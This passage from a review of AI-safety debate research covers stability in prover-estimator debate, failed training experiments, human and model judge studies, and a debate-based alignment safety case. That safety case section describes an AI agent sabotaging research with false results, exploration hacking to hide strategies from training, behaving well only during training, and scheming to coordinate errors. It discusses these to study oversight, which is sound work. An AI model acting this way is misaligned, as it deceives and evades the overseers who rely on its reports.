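An argument is "suitable" if the prover can answer every subclaim it raises and if small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. The second condition is called stability, and a number ρ (rho) measures it. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged.

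Suppose someone wants to know whether most of 1,200 studies show that a drug works, and 800 of them find that it does. A quarter of those 800, or 200 studies, would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority disappears at most 4% of the time, even if the errors always occur together in the most damaging way, so ρ is 4. In a proof of 1,024 steps in which every step must hold, ρ is 1,024, so each step can be 99.9% likely to be true while the proof is certain to be wrong, as in the obfuscated argument above.

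Stability is necessary because a dishonest estimator can use the honest one's tactic. Given a sound proof of 1,024 steps, it can claim that one unknown step is false and give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. An honest prover who takes the debate down to a single step and shows that it is correct gains only about 0.001, so the training signal is weak. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the earlier one. The number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels of splitting. A proof split into four parts at each of five levels would need about 1,024 debates, which is no better than searching at random.

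The method removes the dishonest debater's advantage, but it also rejects some true answers, because an honest debater still can't win with an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest having debaters give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using their method for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The prover needs only one stable argument for a true answer, even if many of its other arguments are unstable. But stability is close to the robustness that Barnes and Christiano had already asked for, and nobody knows how many important questions have a stable argument.

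### How little the judge needs to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how much of a debate's transcript the judge must read. They show that the saving in their billion-step example extends to every problem that efficient debate can settle. The method is the same: one debater points to a wrong step in the judge's own calculation. The judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

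Debate can't reduce the judge's reading much further. If the answer depends on every bit of a question a million bits long, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. The researchers also find that letting the judge choose at random what to read doesn't meaningfully reduce the amount of reading for the problems of most interest.

This result doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always point to the wrong step. It does suggest that the judge's reading time needn't be the main obstacle to debate. But a person ruling on a single step of a legal argument would probably need to read a good deal of the surrounding argument, whereas the judge in the proof needs only the few bits that the step depends on.

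### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and they later tried 3-billion and 8-billion versions. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, checking the final subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

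Training ran for up to 100 rounds with the smallest model. In every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning once every five rounds because, under the theory, the estimator needs time to adapt to the prover.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed close to zero.

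Guan and Hou trace the failure to four conditions in the theory that didn't hold in practice:

| The theory needs | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| An estimator with accurate probabilities | Its errors varied widely and did not consistently shrink |
| Stable ways of splitting a claim | Subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| Each player adapting to the other | The prover barely changed |
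| A reliable judgement at the last level | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator assigned every subclaim a probability close to 50%, even though its input included the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because ordinary training doesn't lead models to honesty even if the rules make it the best strategy. Their experiment is too small to establish that. The smallest prover received only about 20 updates, one every five rounds. The 8-billion-parameter model needed four days for 120 rounds, and all three models were small by the standards of 2026. Guan and Hou themselves say the likely causes include scale, shallow debates and the lack of direct training in how to split claims. They had also planned a comparison with ordinary debate, but their results don't include one.

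The experiment never tested the protocol's defence against obfuscation either. Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and the prover hadn't learned to split claims sensibly, let alone deceptively. They found that even after training, a small model's subclaims can be too loosely connected for the game to work as intended. They recommend fixing that first, by training the estimator on a cleaned-up set of subclaims before the two models compete.

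### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ask what else a developer would have to show before relying on a model if the training worked. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie does. They don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind yet.

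The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, it runs for perhaps 12 hours, and it sends back something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. The researchers avoid questions that require value judgements. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims.

**The agent has learned to play the debate game well.** This requires training to reach a point where neither player could do much better by changing its strategy. The sketch cites theoretical results for simpler games, but these don't show that the usual training methods would reach that point with language models, and Guan and Hou's experience is a reason to doubt that they would.

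Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. The developer would need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing much reward by leaving strategies untried. One idea is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and use the best one to estimate how much the trained agent should have been able to discover. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.

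With an exploration guarantee, the developer would not have to define or detect scheming, because the guarantee concerns only the reward the model could have earned. But nobody knows how to obtain a reliable one, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. The guarantee would also help little if the judge were bad, because a model that explores thoroughly will find the judge's weaknesses too.

Playing well in a debate means being right nearly all the time, but the developer can't check this directly because the questions are too hard. Buhl and colleagues propose comparing the debate with an imaginary one that explores every possible argument and counterargument, with human judges ruling at the end of every path. The developer then has to show that the real debate gives almost the same answers as the imaginary one, and that the imaginary debate would give correct answers.

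For the first part, Buhl and colleagues rely on the prover-estimator method or something better, which requires stability, but their sketch leaves the evidence for stability blank. The second part may be harder still. A good researcher knows some things from experience that may be impossible to defend step by step. A debater could also change the meaning of a term between subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim would miss the change. Cross-examination could expose this, but the prover-estimator method doesn't include it. Random mistakes by human judges should average out during training, but mistakes they all share won't. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure, and this looks like the weakest point in the second claim, because the other repairs do little good if the judges are consistently wrong.

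**The agent stays honest once it is in use.** This claim could fail if the agent meets unfamiliar problems, or if it behaved well only because it believed it was in training. The proposed answer is to keep training it, with a debate examining every answer and action and the developer updating the model at regular intervals using the same rewards as before. Because these updates come after a delay, they can discourage the agent from repeating a harmful action but can't undo the first one. The claim therefore depends on no small group of actions being able to do serious damage.

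**A few mistakes won't cause a disaster.** If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, that is ten in every thousand. Ten unrelated mistakes might do little harm, but the errors that survive training are the ones the judge can't detect, and a scheming agent could coordinate all ten. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as it could, and rely on the closed datacentre and regular resets to limit the damage.

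The research paper still has to leave the datacentre, and people will act on it. A separate checking model debates the paper several times, on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper could pass and still mislead readers by framing true statements poorly. Debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper would catch some of this, but they think errors that are harmful only in combination may need a different method.

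## Do people judge more accurately after reading a debate?

Since 2022, several experiments have tested whether people judge more accurately with a debate than without one. Two early experiments found no benefit. Two later ones found that people judged correctly about ten percentage points more often after hearing two opposing debaters than after hearing a single advocate.

### A story the judge hasn't read

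All four experiments used QuALITY, the multiple-choice questions that Guan and Hou later used for training. The questions are about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. The researchers kept two of the four options for each question: the correct answer and a wrong answer that readers had found tempting. The later experiments used only the harder questions, which most people had got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text.

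In the later experiments, the debaters read the whole story and the judge read none of it. Researchers call this set-up information asymmetry. It stands in for the gap between a very capable model and its supervisor, except that here the researchers know the correct answers and can score the judge. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge doesn't help the judge much.

The debaters can quote the story, and software marks every quotation that matches the text exactly. So the judge knows the quoted words are in the story, but not what the debater has left out. Suppose the question is whether a pilot abandoned his crew out of fear or under orders. One debater quotes the pilot saying that headquarters had called him back. The opponent can then quote a later page where the pilot admits he invented the call.

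The researchers assign the sides in these experiments, as in the 2018 image experiment. The experiments therefore test whether people can recognise the better-supported answer, but not whether debaters would choose to defend it.

### Why the comparison is consultancy

A judge might do better after a debate simply because the debaters supplied useful quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy to isolate the effect of having an opponent. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions. The consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge reads up to the same amount in both settings.

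Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one model tries to convince a person who can't check its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to ordinary use of a chat assistant, where someone has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

Training needs a judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones, and making the consultant wrong half the time tests that ability. A good assistant is wrong much less often. If it were right 90% of the time, a user who believed everything it wrote would also be right 90% of the time, more often than the judges in any of these debates. But that user's judgments would be useless for training, because the user would reward every mistake.

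### Two early failures

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each writer read a story and argued for one of two answers to a question about it, using up to 500 characters and one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

The judges were 194 crowd-workers. They could see the story for only 90 seconds, and could click on a quotation to find it in the text. They earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right. Some questions came with the story alone, some with the story and both writers' quotations, and some with the arguments as well. The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments.

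A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. More time didn't seem to help, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Each writer had worked without seeing the opposing case, and Parrish and colleagues suggested that the writers might have needed to respond to each other.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still performed about as well without any arguments.

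### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited better debaters and gave the judges more time. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, and served as both debaters and judges. Judges questioned the debaters between rounds and decided when to end the debate. After each session, the judges learned the correct answer so they could improve.

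Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and debaters revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for consultants. Having an opponent seems to have made each claim more informative. A judge has some reason to believe a claim that the other debater can't refute, even without a quotation.

Judges also had to say how confident they were, and they received a score of

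log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who answers 50% immediately scores −1. One who correctly says 90% scores about −0.15, while one who gives the correct answer only a 5% chance scores about −4.3. The average was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. So even with 84% accuracy, the average judge scored only slightly better than someone who always answered 50%, partly because confident mistakes are so expensive. Judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right 88% of the time.

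The difference between 84% and 74% is also less certain than it looks. It is statistically significant (p = 0.04) if every session is treated as independent, but the same people judged many sessions, and some debates shared a story or a question. The team also introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, when the mix of participants had changed. They ran further checks to allow for some of these problems.

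In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Better debaters might miss important evidence less often, but better consultants would probably hide it more effectively.

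The team also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did, often repeated itself, and was bad at lying. When it argued for a wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the correct one. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

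### Model debaters and the effect of persuasiveness

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a positive result with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per debater per round. To make GPT-4 Turbo more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of an argument. Another model, without access to the story, then picked the version it rated most likely to convince the judge.

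The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a training and test period. They chose those who agreed with one another and explained their judgements well, because a developer might not have correct answers to check judges against. The judges practised for five weeks before the final test. In all, they made 6,476 judgements over more than a thousand hours, an average of at least nine minutes each.

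| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A single consultant raised people's accuracy by 18 percentage points over having no help, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10. Model judges gained little from a consultant and much more from a debate. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 92.5% when it could read the story itself, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap between having no help and reading the story.

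Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right than in the 2023 experiment. When the researchers dropped every verdict below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct. A developer could use only these confident verdicts as training rewards, but this would leave out the questions that judges found hardest.

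Khan and colleagues also asked whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters get more persuasive. They built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection and revision, and ran a tournament with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each debater got one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If two copies of a debater meet, and its rating for correct answers is d points higher, the formula predicts that

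P(the correct side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a difference, d, of 100 points, the judge would be right about 64% of the time, and with 200 points about 76%. In the tournament, the debaters that won more often also had a larger d. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, the judge's verdicts were more accurate when the debater was more persuasive.

As the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, accuracy rose in debate but fell in consultancy, because consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones. Proponents of debate hope for this pattern, since a developer can measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answer.

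The evidence for this trend is still limited. The researchers measured it with model judges, not people. The underlying model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness, so the more persuasive debaters may also have understood the story better. Choosing among 16 arguments also optimizes a debater far less than training it to win would. The models had already been trained with RLHF, which may have made them better at defending the truth than at lying, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

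### Why the results differ

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters | Language models |
| Rounds | 1 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Judges | 194 crowd-workers | 19 participants, who also debated | 21 people, selected and trained |
| What judges saw of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | Quotations only | Quotations only |
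| Main comparison | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Effect of debate | No clear gain | 84%, up from 74% | 88%, up from 78% |

The number of rounds probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The second round in the 2022 follow-up didn't help, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were about as accurate with one turn as with two. Verified quotations don't explain the difference either, because the crowd-workers, unlike the later judges, could check quotations in their original context.

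The participants' skill and effort are more likely explanations. The crowd-workers typically answered in about a minute. The later judges spent much longer on each question and had more practice, and in the 2024 experiment the researchers had removed the weaker judges. The results may therefore show what careful, trained judges can do, and a developer who hired many low-paid raters might not see the same benefit.

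The choice of comparison also matters. The crowd-workers' best condition already gave them quotations chosen by both sides, while a judge in a consultancy gets evidence from only one. Some of debate's advantage could therefore come from the opponent's quotations rather than its arguments. The amount of evidence can't explain the advantage in the 2023 experiment, because debaters quoted less than consultants did. But two people looking for opposing evidence may find more relevant passages than one, and neither of the later experiments included quotations without arguments in its main comparison.

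### Does the hidden story make judging too easy?

A critic could object that information asymmetry makes claims unusually easy for the judge to check. Software confirms that a quotation is real, the judge needs only ordinary reading skills to understand it, and an opponent can supply missing information in a sentence. With a difficult proof or a disputed experiment, the judge might have all the relevant text and still not understand it.

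Khan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect useful debates to rely on some equivalent of these quotations, such as experimental data in physics or a simulator in mathematics.

The objection doesn't account for debate's advantage over consultancy, because consultants' quotations were also verified and dishonest consultants still fooled many judges. Real quotations can mislead, and an opponent helps by pointing out what they omit. It is uncertain whether an opponent helps as much when the judge has nothing comparable to verified quotations to check.

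*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which models argued over which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, and people with no programming experience judged who was right. A gap in skill is harder to close than a gap in information, because a judge can see the code and still not understand it. The researchers stopped after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Even if judges did well against these models, that would be little evidence of how they would do against models that can argue well for wrong answers.

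The experiments also used free-form debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and forms an overall view. Under the stricter 2018 proposal, the judge needed to settle only the last point in dispute. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the argument that a judge can check one small step and trust the rest. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies the free-form version.

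*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on the objection, because its debaters had no hidden text to draw on, only what they had learned in training. Its five experiments involved 507 people in total and covered little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing claims, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Each judge evaluated a single debate.

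People chose the correct claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. So an opponent can help even when the judge has no verified quotations to rely on. But 57.6% is far below the 84% and 88% in the QuALITY experiments, and not much better than guessing between two claims. The low starting figure also makes the improvement look larger, because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, and anyone who starts below 50% would improve by guessing at random.

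## Do weaker AI judges gain from debates between stronger models?

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model weaker than the debaters as the judge. Khan and colleagues' model judges gained a lot from debate, but they were judging debates about stories they hadn't read. In later experiments, the judge could see the whole question, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability.

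### What a model judge can stand in for

When the judge is a model, researchers can control how much weaker it is than the debaters by picking a smaller or larger model. They can also give the same judge the same question with and without a debate, because it won't remember its first attempt. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* for nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls.

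Experiments like this can show whether debate helps a judge that is weaker than the debaters, and which rules work better, but not how accurate human judges would be. A small model may slip on arithmetic that a patient person would get right, yet know more chemistry than most people. If it comes from the same family as the debaters, it may also share their blind spots. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models have had little practice at judging, because their training mostly teaches them to answer questions directly. Carro and colleagues found that, given the same kind of debate, people corrected their judgements while weaker models did not.

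The experiments with judges described below all use existing models prompted to debate or judge, without training any debater to win. As in Khan and colleagues' study, the models' earlier training may also have made them poor liars.

### Debate compared with a judge working alone

In the 2024 experiments, copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, all far weaker than the models of 2026. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Five other tasks had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth used college-level questions with images.

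Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably made consultancy easy to beat. A harder test is whether debate beats the judge's own unaided answer. With a hidden article it did, except for Gemma 7B, although every judge did better still when it could simply read the article. On the five tasks with no hidden text, the result depended on the judge:

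| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

The results for the two middle judges are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters no stronger than itself. Debate gave the two middle judges a small benefit or none.

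The researchers also looked at cases where a model defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges believed a lone consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some of the right ones. Debate and consultancy led to about the same overall accuracy on tasks without hidden text, but consultancy led to higher accuracy on tasks with a hidden article. Debate may still be the better source of rewards, because a judge who believes every confident answer will reinforce the model's mistakes.

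Changes to the debate made little difference. One round worked about as well as three. Having the debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts won them more debates but didn't make the judge significantly more accurate. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy slightly, mainly when the article was hidden from the judge, so the clearer trend that Khan and colleagues found may not hold for other kinds of question.

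### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models in a set-up closer to training. A proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees, so neither model has to defend a position it thinks is false. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge, who can see the problem and the solution, rules the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

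The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A follow-up by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added more than 700 hard mathematics problems. A program can check the answers to all these tasks, so the researchers could score every verdict.

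The main score for judges is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it never catches a mistake. The scores below compare a judge that sees only the solution with one that also reads the proposer's defence (consultancy), the critic's first statement, or the full debate.

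| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
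| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. All three maths judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its work than when they saw only the solution, so part of debate's advantage on maths came from reversing that drop. For gpt-oss, this accounts for the whole advantage, since the judge did just as well with the solution alone as with a debate.

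Most of the improvement in the logic and code experiments came from catching wrong solutions. Where debate helped, the rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. These figures match the published accuracy results only if they are percentages of all verdicts, not just verdicts on wrong solutions. If so, the judge caught roughly 24 to 28 more of every 100 wrong solutions.

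With the larger Qwen pairing, debate had a 14-point advantage in macro-F1 on code. A commenter objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even if it is only guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that guessing at the observed acceptance rates would have given debate an advantage of only about one point. The advantage fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

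### One critique gives nearly all the benefit

On the logic and code tasks where debate helped, judges who read only the critic's first statement did about as well as judges who read the whole debate, and the verdicts matched in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge rules.

This may be because their critics had no incentive to mislead. A reply is most useful when an objection is false, and these critics made few false objections. Their usual mistake was to approve a wrong solution. If a developer trained the critic to win, the proposer might need a chance to reply. The researchers limit the finding to judging with existing models, and say that the later speeches could still be useful in training.

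### Why the critic must be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 solutions, 70 correct and 30 wrong. Working alone, the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and rejects 12 of the wrong ones, so 77 of its verdicts are right. A better critic recognises the same 65 correct solutions but spots 24 of the wrong ones. If the judge adopts the critic's view each time, it gets 89 right and accepts six wrong solutions instead of 18.

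Now suppose the critic also spots only 12 errors. A judge that follows the critic still gets 77 right, even if the two notice different errors. To do better, the judge would have to work out which of the critic's objections were sound.

In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critic's macro-F1 was almost the same as the judge's when working alone. Where debate helped, the judge's score after reading the critique was within three points of the critic's own. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them didn't predict whether debate would help, because this was true of every debater, including those in the pairings where debate failed. Debaters' success rates were 76–91% at checking and 60–74% at producing.

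The judge also had to check the critique. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can work through the code with an empty list. In the successful pairings, the judges did some checking in at least 91% of the debate verdicts they got right. The gpt-oss judge did so in only 31% after a full debate, down from 82% after consultancy. It tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it.

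These checking rates leave out the verdicts that judges got wrong, which is where a misleading critic would have done harm. In the follow-up, the larger Qwen judge's recall on the code problems, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably often just accepting the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check for itself.

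That weakens the result as evidence for debate. The original proposal assumes that a judge can tell which side is right even when the debaters are trying to win. Here the judge could do well by trusting a more capable model that was trying to help. The commenter who had questioned macro-F1 also called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" because it wasn't adversarial. The researchers accept this description and plan to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debates in training. They tested only a handful of pairings, always with a judge and critic from the same model family, and the more capable pairings benefited most. Their rule about critics and judges plausibly explains these results but still needs testing on other models.

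### When checking a few facts makes the judge worse

Letting the judge check a few facts did harm in a small experiment from 2026. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. Both had a page-long description of the country. The judge couldn't see the description, but it could, a fixed number of times, ask another model whether the description supported a particular claim.

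| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The percentages show how often the dishonest debater won. The larger judge was nearly always right with no checks, but made more than four times as many mistakes with one or two. The smaller judge also made more mistakes with checks, but some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

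In one debate, the honest side said that a government had paid a fine. The judge asked the checking model whether the government had paid "without dispute". The description didn't mention a dispute, so the model should have replied that it didn't address the point, but it said no. The judge then trusted the honest debater less, even though the debater had been right about the fine. Mistakes of this kind caused about 60% of the larger judge's new errors. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted the rest of that debater's case.

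A better checking model would prevent many of the first kind of error, so this isn't a general argument against verification. In 39 debates where the larger judge could make 20 checks, the dishonest side never won. The harm came from judges reading too much into the answers to one or two checks. In the ledger example, a single look-up was enough because the debate had already narrowed the dispute to one payment. These judges had to pick a claim to check from a free-form debate, and checking it often didn't settle the dispute.

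### Looking for the crux together

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (ICML 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues propose having the models cooperate instead of compete. Two strong models, called consultants, answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points where they conflict, and says which side has the better argument on each. They are trying to find the crux, the disputed premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or switches to the other's. They repeat this for up to five turns, stopping if they agree, and a weaker judge gives the final verdict.

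The researchers used 620 difficult, mostly graduate-level questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was initially right. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 62.1% accuracy with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with standard debate.

The comparison is fair in that both methods used the same models and questions. But a judge could get 50% by guessing at random, since exactly one of the two answers is right.

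| Way of choosing between the two answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Judge reads both consultants' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trust the stronger consultant | 64.6% |

Standard debate failed completely here, so a method can beat it by a wide margin without being very good. Disagreement resolution scores about five points higher than separate arguments with no discussion, but slightly lower than always trusting the stronger consultant. Trusting the stronger consultant requires no discussion or judge, although a developer would have to know which consultant was stronger.

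Jiang and colleagues checked whether the imbalance between the consultants explained their result. They discarded questions until each consultant was right about half the time, so that a judge could not gain by always trusting the same one. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, averaging about 59% to debate's 42%. The discussion therefore seems to favour the right answer, at least modestly. Debate's 42% is harder to interpret, because a judge choosing at random between the two answers would have scored 50%.

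The 62.1% figure also mostly reflects which consultant gave way, rather than how well the judge chose. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. When both settled on the wrong answer, the judge lost its only warning sign and almost never noticed the error. Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by their unaided accuracy on each set of questions. The method beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but fell behind it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones.

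Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honestly looking for the answer. That is reasonable for getting better advice from today's models, but it leaves out the problem that debate was meant to solve. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that two models rewarded for agreeing could learn to agree on a convenient falsehood.

### Multi-agent debate

Many papers use "debate" for a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The system then usually takes the most common answer. There is no weaker judge and no model is rewarded for refuting an opponent, so the method is a way to get better answers rather than to supervise a model. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between deliberation and debate before a judge.

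The natural comparison for debate is a majority vote, in which the models answer separately without seeing each other's work. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that multi-agent debate did no better than voting on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of responses. Choi and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025 using a mathematical model in which reading the other answers is as likely to move an agent away from the truth as towards it. In this model, discussion alone does not improve answers on average, and the benefit comes from the vote.

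Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend this model by letting agents judge the reasoning they read. Discussion then helps if an agent can tell good reasoning from bad, but the benefit shrinks with each round. The agents also become more alike as they read the same material, which makes the vote less useful. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

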